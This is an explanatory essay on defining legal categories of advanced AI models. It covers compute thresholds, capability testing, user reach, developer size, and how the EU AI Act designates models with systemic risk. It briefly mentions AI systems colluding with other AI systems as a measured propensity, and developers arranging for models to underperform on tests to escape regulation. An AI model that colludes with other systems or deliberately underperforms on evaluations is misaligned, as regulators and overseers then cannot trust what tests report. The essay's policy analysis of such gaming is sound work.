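# Regulatory Categories for AI Based on Measured Capabilities

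## What a capability is and what a regulatory category does

A regulatory category is a class of things to which a law attaches duties. Several AI laws and bills create a category for the most advanced models and place extra duties on their developers, such as reporting to the government or running a risk management programme. Applying such a law requires deciding which models belong in the category. The most advanced models are usually called "frontier AI", but *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out that the term has no single agreed definition. One definition covers general-purpose models that equal or surpass the best current models. Another covers highly capable models whose abilities could seriously endanger the public. Under the first definition, a model drops out of the category once enough better models overtake it, even if it is still dangerous enough to meet the second.

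*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the likely results of leaving a regulatory term undefined: cautious companies follow rules that don't apply to them, others break the rules by accident and face penalties, and the public gets more litigation and less protection. A definition can be based on what a developer spent, how many people use the model, or what the model can do. Categories based on measured capabilities are of the third kind, and they depend on some distinctions that everyday talk about AI tends to blur.

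### Models, systems and capabilities

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is one or more models together with the interface, tools, instructions and safeguards around them. A chatbot on a phone is a system, and the network of trained numbers that produces its sentences is the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) counts the trained parameters and their architecture as the model. It treats the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and any database the chatbot consults as parts of the system outside the model.

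A Chinese court also had to distinguish a model from the application built around it in the AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues discuss. The court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material. It found that the components they had added to the model had brought out the obscene output, so it placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model.

The line between a model and a system matters for a category based on capabilities because the same model can do more in one system than in another. With a web browser, a place to run code and more computing for each answer, it may finish tasks that it fails on its own. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore say a tester should record the exact version of the model, whether someone has fine-tuned it (trained it further for a purpose), the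 settings, the tools, and the limit on queries or text. Without that record, someone who reads that "the model scored 80%" can't tell which version or setup produced the score.

A capability is what a model or system can do under suitable conditions. Testers can only observe performance, such as a model's answer to a particular question. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 programming problems that each count as solved if the code runs correctly. A benchmark score can overstate or understate a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a model may fail an item it could have solved because the wording was ambiguous, the output happened to go wrong on that attempt, or the scoring program misread the answer. The paper treats only a pattern that is consistent across groups of similar items as a capability.

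Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the same idea in the language of psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits. A capability is a hidden property of the system that explains and predicts its success on many tasks, and having more of it never makes success less likely. In the standard model the probability of success on a task is

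P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get harder. With a = 1, a system whose ability is two units above the difficulty succeeds about 88% of the time. At the same level it succeeds half the time, and two units below, about 12%. If the model fits, a regulator can use θ to predict success on tasks that nobody has tested yet, provided someone can rate their difficulty. The bare score on one benchmark gives much less to go on.

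"Systemic capability" has no settled legal meaning. For a regulatory category, it matters in the sense of a broad ability of the whole system that shows across many tasks. Planning qualifies because it affects how well a system organises a trip, runs a series of experiments or breaks into a computer network, while translating Danish recipes is too narrow to qualify. The phrase is easy to confuse with "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act defines as a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets those capabilities as necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk, since one of the most advanced models could pose no such risk if it had near-perfect safeguards.

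### Propensity and risk

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that could produce the best allocation of staff to tasks but regularly doesn't, because it favours one gender or age group.

Propensities also have to be measured differently from capabilities, because too much of a propensity can be as bad as too little. One of their test questions offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless system picks the $500 and an overcautious one picks the $10, so a system succeeds only if its risk aversion falls within a certain range. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models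 also distinguishes capabilities from propensities. The list used in *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) classifies controlling physical systems as a capability and colluding with other AI systems as a propensity.

A category would be hard to base on propensities alone because they change so easily. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shifted models' propensities by changing the instructions in the prompt, and a developer could presumably move a system out of a category the same way. Still, the same experiments showed that capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did separately. A category based on capabilities sorts systems only by what they could do, so the duties attached to it have to address much of what they will do.

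A model's risk depends on how it is deployed as well as on what it can do. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes capability as technological potential, with consequences that depend on the organisations, infrastructure and markets around it. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws can help a bank's security team fix them, but if it is free to download, attackers can use it too.

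Because risk is hard to measure, legislators use proxies that are easier to measure. The most common is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) puts the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and of 10^26 at about $70 million, excluding staff costs. Compute is a proxy for capability, since models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and capability is in turn a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions that rely on a proxy for another proxy are especially likely to drift from their purpose. Measuring capabilities directly removes the need for compute as a proxy, but capability is still a proxy for risk.

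### What a category does in law

A law's material scope is what the law covers. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) separates this from who must comply, where, and from when. Legislators often define material scope with a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it.

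Such rules are common in law. A US bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as systemically important and gets closer attention from the Federal Reserve. A US business with gross revenue under $500,000 a year is exempt from certain record-keeping duties. A bank with $249 billion in assets is unlikely to be much safer than one with $251 billion. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that most risks vary continuously while a threshold makes a sharp cut, and that every threshold is therefore a compromise between what legislators care about and what someone can measure.

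How accurately a category must sort models depends on the duties it triggers. If it requires only a short notice to a regulator, a developer whose model is wrongly included loses an afternoon. If it requires outside audits and a delay before release, wrongly including a model could put a small company out of business, and wrongly excluding one could allow a dangerous model to be released without an audit.

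Categories for AI come in three basic forms: the switch, the ladder and the matrix.

A switch is a yes-or-no test. Executive Order 14110, a US order issued in 2023 and since rescinded, used one for general-purpose models, applying its reporting duties only to those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A switch is the easiest form to understand and apply, but also the coarsest.

A ladder has several levels, each with heavier duties than the one below. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed one with five levels, from no regulation for harmless systems to a ban for the most dangerous. A ladder can match duties to danger more closely, but someone has to assign each system to a level, and the people who know a system best often have reasons to prefer a low one.

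A matrix describes a system along several dimensions at once. For example, a framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, classifies AI systems by their context of use, data, model, and task and output. A matrix captures the most about a system, but it also takes the most work, and its many details are the most likely to go out of date.

A switch is a ladder with two rungs, and a ladder is a matrix with one dimension. Measuring groups of capabilities produces a matrix, in which a system might have level 4 in reasoning, level 2 in planning and level 5 in cyberattack. A legal duty either applies or doesn't, so the law needs a rule for converting those levels into a single level or a yes-or-no answer. The choice of rule can decide whether a system is covered. This one would be covered if a single level 5 were enough, but not if the average had to reach 4, because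 its average is about 3.7.

### Six tests of a category

Schuett derived requirements for legal definitions from higher-ranking law and good legislative practice in the EU and the United States, but thought the list was probably incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues add practical concerns specific to AI thresholds. Together with the problem of gaming, these requirements and concerns yield six tests for any proposed category.

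1. It tracks the risk. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the aim of the law. If the aim is to prevent misuse of some dangerous skill, the category should sort models by tests of that skill. If the aim is to spare start-ups, it should sort companies by size.

2. It is neither too wide nor too narrow. A category that is too wide offends against proportionality, the principle that EU action may not go beyond what the treaties' objectives require. One that is too narrow fails to do its job. Schuett's examples come from attempts to define AI as the ability to achieve goals. Such a definition takes in game-playing programs that need no regulation and leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. The car is an awkward case for capability categories in general. They catch systems that are dangerous because they are competent, and can miss those that are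 dangerous because they are not.

3. A developer can tell in advance whether it applies. The EU principle of legal certainty and the US doctrine against vague statutes both require this. Timing matters as well as wording. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but learns the test results only once there is a model to test and the number of users only after release. A duty about the handling of training data is of little use if the developer discovers after training that it applied.

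4. It is affordable to check, preferably by someone other than the developer. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI law under which companies decided for themselves whether they fell within its scope, with little compliance to show for it. For capabilities there is the further difficulty that a suitable test may not exist. *Bench-2-CoP* compared existing benchmarks with the thirteen capabilities in the EU's Code of Practice in August 2025. It found no questions at all for three of them, and just 17 for capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

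5. It is hard to game. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies may work around thresholds or definitions to lighten their duties. A developer can stop training just short of a compute limit, or arrange for a model to do badly on a test. Goodhart's law is the general form of the worry: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

6. It is possible to update. In the 1990s US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it again and again. Eventually, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the unit itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want a way to replace the metric as well as the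 number, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the same demand of any threshold that triggers an audit.

Some of these tests conflict. A number fixed in a statute lets developers plan, but it is also the thing most likely to become outdated. The conflict between the first test and the third is harder to avoid, because the evidence a developer has before training is the least informative about risk, and the most informative evidence, harm after release, arrives last.

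## Choosing what the category should rest on

A legislator can sort AI models by training compute, capabilities, intended use, number of users, or the size of the developer. Most of these criteria have precedents in other areas of law, and Bommasani and colleagues give several. US workplace safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs. The Clean Air Act requires permits for some plants that emit at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year. Makers of children's products must keep lead below 100 parts per million in laboratory tests, and the EU imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

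For AI, the five bases differ in when someone can apply them, what they cost to check and how they go wrong.

| Basis | How to determine it | When it becomes known | Cost of checking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The developer or deployer states the purpose | Before release, but users can change it | Low | A general-purpose model has no single use |
| Training compute | Count the operations, from the model's design or hardware records | Before training, as an estimate | Low to calculate, higher to verify independently | Capability can rise without more training compute |
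| Measured capability | Test the model | After training, before release | High | Tests may be missing, outdated or gamed |
| Reach | Collect user counts from the companies that host the model | After release | Low for the hosts | Misses a dangerous model with few users |
| Developer's size or spending | Read the company's accounts | Before training | Low, unless AI spending must be separated out | Misses small developers with powerful models |

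### Intended use

Schuett compared describing risky AI in a law by technique, by application and by capability. Only applications met the requirement that a law not cover too much, because a law often targets the risks of one particular use, such as software that advises judges. Capabilities did not meet it, because an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, but only the robot is likely to injure somebody.

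Capabilities did better than the other two on flexibility, since new techniques and new applications keep appearing. They also met the precision criterion, but this result may not carry over to measured capabilities. Schuett's examples are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a system can act on its physical surroundings or make decisions without a human. Reasoning and skill at cyberattacks come in degrees, so a law that uses them is precise only if it specifies a test and a cut-off.

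Intended use works badly as a basis for categorizing general-purpose models. The same model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry, and its developer can't list everything that customers will do with it. Schuett expected this problem to arise with future systems that have human-level ability across most tasks, and suggested that their regulation might shift towards capabilities. Use is still a sensible basis for regulating harms that depend on the setting in which a model is used. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, leaves discrimination in hiring and education to rules about applications, however much compute went into training the model.

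### The case for training compute

Compute is easy to count by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they run. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so 10^25 operations would take about 1,000 of them a year at full speed. Developers can estimate the total before training begins, so a law can attach duties to the training, such as protecting the model from theft.

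Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade. A developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, but a developer can lower a benchmark score without making the model much weaker. A high compute threshold also spares universities and start-ups, which can't afford large training runs.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece in Transformer, adds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear first in models above a high threshold. On this view, a compute threshold only has to cover the first model with a dangerous ability, and it matters less if smaller models later catch up. That helps a regulator who wants early warning, but it is less useful for keeping the ability out of the wrong hands, since a small model that catches up a year later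 may be easier to obtain.

It is less clear whether outsiders can verify compute. Heim and Koessler count verifiability as an advantage, because cloud companies can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design. But Ansari found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on developers' self-reported figures (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Cloud billing records could serve as a check today, but each provider sees only its own customers, and the records don't cover a developer's own data centres. Counters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely.

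An advantage of capability tests is that an outside tester may be able to reproduce a developer's results, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. Checking the number of training operations the same way would mean repeating a $70 million training run, which is impractical.

### The case against it

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found no justification in any policy for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over some other number. Hooker also pointed to small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because compute also depends on the amount of training data, and a small model can train for a long time. But Hooker attributes such results to cleaner data and better training methods, which have also let developers get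 more from each operation.

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g every year. If the capability takes C operations today, it will take C/g^t after t years, and it will drop below a fixed threshold T after

t = log(C/T) / log(g)

years. If g is 3, a capability that now takes ten times the threshold will slip under it in about 2.1 years. If g is 10, it will take one year. A fixed threshold can thus stop working within the time it takes to pass and apply a law.

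The present value of g is uncertain. The most striking recent data concern pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen after the first and usually longest stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

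The analysis plots loss against release dates, so it combines the effects of better methods and larger training runs, and doesn't show that g has risen sevenfold. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offered the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and resumed scaling at about the same time. The cause of the acceleration matters for compute thresholds because Heim and Koessler expected the relationship between compute and risk to change only gradually. That expectation already looks wrong if better methods caused most of the acceleration, but it may still hold if larger training runs did, because a threshold would register the extra compute.

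A rule that counts only pretraining compute can also miss improvements from later stages of training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because the later stages usually added about 1% to the compute. But even then, those stages could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. Developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A rule that counted only pretraining would probably have treated them alike.

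A model can also perform better after training has finished if it reasons for longer before it answers, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 with enough computing at the time of use. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found faster progress on three of four measures from around the time that developers increased both this computing and reinforcement learning. The two changes came within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

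A law could also try to count computing at the time of use. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that the same model could be above such a threshold for one customer and below it for another, depending on how each uses it. Using more computing at this stage to get around a training threshold has limits, though, because a model at the level of GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its usual computing without a lot of further research.

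Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is another way to stay below a compute threshold. The small model picks up much of the larger one's behaviour for a fraction of the compute, so a rule based only on compute could impose heavy duties for the larger model and none for the smaller.

All these problems make a compute threshold too narrow. It can also become too wide as more developers can afford to cross it. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, cites Epoch AI figures that identify Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 operations and project roughly 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives separate median forecasts of 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by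 the end of 2028.

A regulator has reasons to move the compute threshold in both directions. Better methods are a reason to lower it, so that it still covers models as capable as before. Cheaper computing and the growing number of covered models are reasons to raise it. Hooker proposes a threshold set each year at a percentile of the models released, using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would cover the same share of each year's models regardless of how many were dangerous.

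Pretraining loss might replace compute as the basis for the category. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common measure for AI developers, to inform shared safety standards. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability and capability predicts risk, so using loss would remove one link. It would also reflect better training methods, which a count of operations can't. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it would have missed the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. A legal threshold would also need a common test text. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which a regulator can't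 simply run through another company's model.

### Measured capability

Testing a model's capabilities directly avoids most of these difficulties. If the category covers models that can carry out a cyberattack, it includes a distilled model with that ability and excludes a large model without it, regardless of training compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* therefore predicts that a definition based on capabilities will stay useful for longer as training becomes more efficient.

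Tests are expensive, as well as coming too late for rules about training. Someone has to build a test that measures the right ability, get access to the model, and work out how to get its best performance. Developers and regulators also have to agree on which tests to trust. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers and regulators could start with the tests that government institutes in the US and UK run before release, and with the capability thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks.

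*Legal Considerations* discusses two alternatives to defining the category by capability. One is to define it by risk itself, which would let a regulator exempt a very capable model that has proved safe. The other is to define it by how little anyone knows about the model, so that a model would leave the category once regulators understood it well enough. US chemicals law similarly treats any substance missing from an official list as new. Both ideas fit the purpose of the law better than a count of operations, but a regulator would still have to test what a model can do before judging its risk or calling it familiar.

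### Reach

Some harms grow with the number of users, even if the model's capabilities are ordinary. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on bias. A chatbot that leans slightly towards one side of a political question has little effect on any one person but could shift public opinion if millions of people consult it. They think that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that harms of this kind are almost certainly happening already.

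Reach here means the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes somebody who types a question into a chatbot, but not somebody who only reads an article the chatbot wrote. If readers counted, nearly everyone on the internet would be a user of every major model.

Each company that hosts a model would report three numbers a month:

- registered users who sent the model more than N requests through an app or website
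- unique internet addresses that did so without registering
- customers who did so through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model

The regulator would choose N, which should be above 1 so that people who try the model once don't count. It would then add up the numbers for each model across all hosts.

People who use a model through an API customer's product are the hardest to count. If a company builds a homework app on someone else's model and 200,000 students use it, the model's host sees only one customer. Röttger and colleagues would have the app company report its users too, for a total of 200,001, which includes a negligible double count of one. They reject public figures such as downloads and search volume, which don't show how many people use a model in a given month. They also reject surveys, since most people don't know which version of a model they are talking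 to.

The proposal has two thresholds based on user numbers. Hosts would have to report once they had a certain number of users, probably in the thousands, which by the study's estimate would bring in hundreds of companies. Reach would count towards a model's classification only at a much higher level, perhaps millions of users. Because nobody yet has good figures for use within the EU, reporting would start several months before the regulator set either threshold.

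Reach is a poor guide to misuse. A model that could help design a weapon is dangerous with even one user, and its users can be counted only once it is public. Counting each version separately may also understate reach, since a developer that replaces its models every few months could spread its users over several of them. The study also leaves out people who run a model privately on their own machines, and it doesn't consider where a model is used, so ten hospitals that rely on one for diagnosis would barely add to the count. Reach therefore works better as an additional way for a model to qualify for a category than as the only way.

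### The developer's size or spending

The argument for regulating developers instead of models starts with the fact that companies can avoid a compute threshold. A company can move its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, from training models to running them, or from one large model to several smaller ones, but its total spending on AI includes all of these. The company also knows its budget before it trains anything. Many precautions apply to the whole company too, such as guarding its models against theft, protecting whistleblowers and supervising how staff use unreleased models.

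Bommasani and colleagues advise against basing the category on general measures of company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small developer can build a very influential model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by number of employees, while a large company in another industry could fall under the law because it was trying out AI. A threshold on AI spending would deal with the last two objections, since a supermarket chain's experiments cost little compared with OpenAI's budget. But the threshold would still miss a small developer with a powerful model. A company's budget also doesn't show which of its models needs the heavier duties, since the same company may make both a spam filter and one of the world's most capable models.

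Spending on a single model is more specific, but it depends on assumptions about prices. The final version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. *Legal Considerations* assumed that any model with that much compute would cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million used what they called an optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. The same model could be inside or outside the category depending on which prices the developer used. Prices also fall. Heim and Koessler cite a figure that computing power per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years for AI chips. At that rate, a $70 million training run would cost about $7 million after seven years.

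A developer's size can still help decide who must comply once a law has used another criterion to define which models it covers. California's current law defines a frontier model by compute, then reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. This spares small companies from those rules even when their models are as dangerous as those of large ones.

### Compute first, then capability

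Heim and Koessler propose using compute to choose which models to examine, rather than which safety measures to require. A developer whose planned training run exceeds the compute threshold would notify the regulator, secure the model and test it. The test results would then determine which further measures the developer must take. The law could require some precautions from the start, as long as the developer could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary.

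The design matches the cost of a duty to the quality of the evidence. Compute is a crude sign of risk, so it triggers duties that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse, while capability is a better sign and can justify expensive ones. US environmental regulators do something similar when they check whether a contaminant's concentration passes a set level before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment.

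Hooker's criticisms have less force against this design because a harmless model above the threshold faces only testing and some temporary precautions. Bommasani and colleagues also conclude that if a law uses compute at all, it works best as a first filter. Ansari accepts compute as a useful pre-screen for training, but not for what happens after training.

The main weakness of using a compute threshold to decide which models to test is that dangerous models below the threshold are missed. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of them with some dangerous ability, and 60 models exceed the threshold, including 9 of the dangerous ones. Testers examine 60 models instead of 1,000. If the tests work, 51 models are exempted from further duties and the 9 dangerous ones are not, but the tenth dangerous model is never tested. Lowering the threshold until 200 models exceed it might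 bring in the tenth, but testers would have to examine 140 more models.

Efficiency gains, distillation and extra computing at the time of use all increase the number of dangerous models below the compute threshold. A regulator that uses the threshold only to select models for testing therefore needs to set it lower than if the threshold alone decided the outcome, and needs other ways to send a model for testing. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that the numerical threshold has missed. A law could also require a test for any model distilled from one already in the category, or for any model with more than a set number of users.

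## How the European Union classifies general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies AI systems by their use and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. Its rules for the most advanced models formally create a category based on measured capability, but in practice training compute still mostly determines which models fall into it.

### Sorting by use

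The Act's rules about use have four levels. The top level is a ban on nine practices. Those listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The second level covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts CVs, marks exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Companies may sell these systems if they meet strict requirements. The third level covers systems with transparency duties. For example, chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to AI since August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Most other systems face no special rules.

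A system's capability hardly affects its risk tier under the Act. A simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a far more capable model isn't until someone uses it for one of the listed purposes. ChatGPT appeared while the EU's legislators were still negotiating the Act, and a model that could do so many things didn't fit a list of uses. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) recounts how the legislators responded by adding separate rules for general-purpose models. Instead of several tiers, those rules have two categories, models with "systemic risk" and models without it.

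### The legal definitions and the role of compute

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk.

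The Act asks up to three questions about a model, and compute plays a different part in each.

| Question | Legal test | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a general-purpose model? (Article 3(63)) | Significant generality and competence at a wide range of tasks | More than 10^23 operations is one part of the Commission's indication |
| Does it have high-impact capabilities? (Articles 3(64) and 51(1)(a)) | Capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption, which the developer may rebut |
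| Should the Commission designate it? (Article 51(1)(b) and Annex XIII) | Capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities | One of seven criteria |

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model mainly by what it can do. The model must show "significant generality" and perform many different tasks competently, and other developers must be able to build it into a variety of products. The definition applies however the developer releases the model, but it excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

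This definition doesn't give developers a way to check whether a model is general enough. The European Commission thought it infeasible to list every ability and task that would qualify, so it offered a rule of thumb in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), 10^23 operations would be enough to train a model of that size on about 17 trillion tokens.

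The definition overrides the rule of thumb when the two conflict. A model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech meets both parts of the rule but isn't general-purpose, because it does only one thing. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations is general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and may consider benchmarks later. It bases its enforcement on its guidelines, but they don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

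Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this test compares a model with others, a model can stop meeting the definition without changing. The Commission expects the standard to rise as the most advanced models improve. The definition does not specify how many models count as the most advanced or how closely another model must match them.

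Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread widely along the value chain, the series of companies that build products on the model. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act gives two ways to classify a general-purpose model as having systemic risk. Under paragraph 1(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. Under paragraph 1(b), it qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under paragraph 2, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities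 if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Paragraph 3 requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary, through delegated acts, which are rules that amend or supplement the non-essential parts of a law.

The legislators treated the compute threshold as a starting point. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes compute as one of the relevant approximations of capability and calls for benchmarks to supplement it (AI Act Service Desk). It also counts the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, whereas Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pretraining.

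According to the guidelines, a model belongs to the category from the moment it meets either condition in Article 51(1). A model that equals the best models should therefore already be in it, even if it was trained with only 9 × 10^24 operations. But until the Commission adopts benchmarks, developers must notify it only on the basis of training compute, apart from a special rule for modified models. The developer of a very capable model trained with less compute could therefore have all the duties of the category and no official way to find out.

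Designation by the Commission can bring such a model in. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for it:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, which the Commission can also estimate from cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's abilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
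- its reach in the EU market, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Of the Act's criteria, only benchmarks and evaluations measure what a model can do. Parameters, data and compute describe what went into it, and user numbers describe how widely it is used. Carey points out that the Act doesn't make clear whether the Commission must consider every criterion, or how much weight each should get. The Commission could therefore treat two models with the same test results differently because one has more users.

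### One model from notification to designation

Suppose a company plans to train a model called Heron. It budgets 8 × 10^24 operations for pretraining, 10^24 for generating synthetic data, and 3 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The pretraining compute alone is below the threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10^25 operations is above it.

The Commission expects the company to make this estimate before the main training run begins. The company then has two weeks to send the Commission the total, to two significant figures, and explain how it calculated it. If the estimate had been 9 × 10^24, the company would not have had to notify the Commission yet, but it would have had to keep counting compute. The Commission treats all later development by the same company as part of the same model's life, so another round of training after release could put Heron above the threshold.

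The company thinks Heron doesn't belong in the category. When it notifies the Commission, it can argue under Article 52(2) that Heron is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk. The company's duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument.

The company could argue that Heron lacks high-impact capabilities. Suppose the best models that year used 6 × 10^26 operations, 50 times as many as Heron. From tests on smaller versions, the company forecasts that Heron will score 60 on a benchmark where the best models score 90. It sends the Commission this forecast, with details of Heron's architecture, training data and expected tools. The burden of proof is on the company, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, and Heron's exceeds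 it by only 20%, so the company has a reasonable chance of succeeding.

The company could instead accept that Heron has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. It couldn't base that argument on Heron's safeguards. If Heron had a filter that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks, the Commission would still consider Heron to pose the risk, and would treat the filter as one of the measures the company must take to reduce it. The category therefore depends on the model's capabilities, even when its developer restricts their use.

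Before rejecting the company's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft of the decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the company learns of the decision. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

Suppose the Commission accepts. A year later, the company has given Heron a web browser and trained it further with reinforcement learning, and 14,000 European businesses use it. In new tests, it does nearly as well as the leading models. The company should probably notify the Commission again, because its old forecast no longer holds. Even if it doesn't, the Commission can designate Heron under Article 52(4) if the scientific panel raises an alert, relying on the test results, the new tools and the number of business users. The company's duties resume when it learns of the designation.

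The company can ask the Commission to reassess the designation once at least six months have passed. It must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation, such as evidence that newer models are far more capable than Heron. If the Commission refuses, the company must wait at least another six months before asking again.

If a company never notified the Commission, the Commission could designate its model for that reason alone, and the duties would apply from the day the model first met the condition in Article 51(1)(a). The Commission could also fine the company.

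### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

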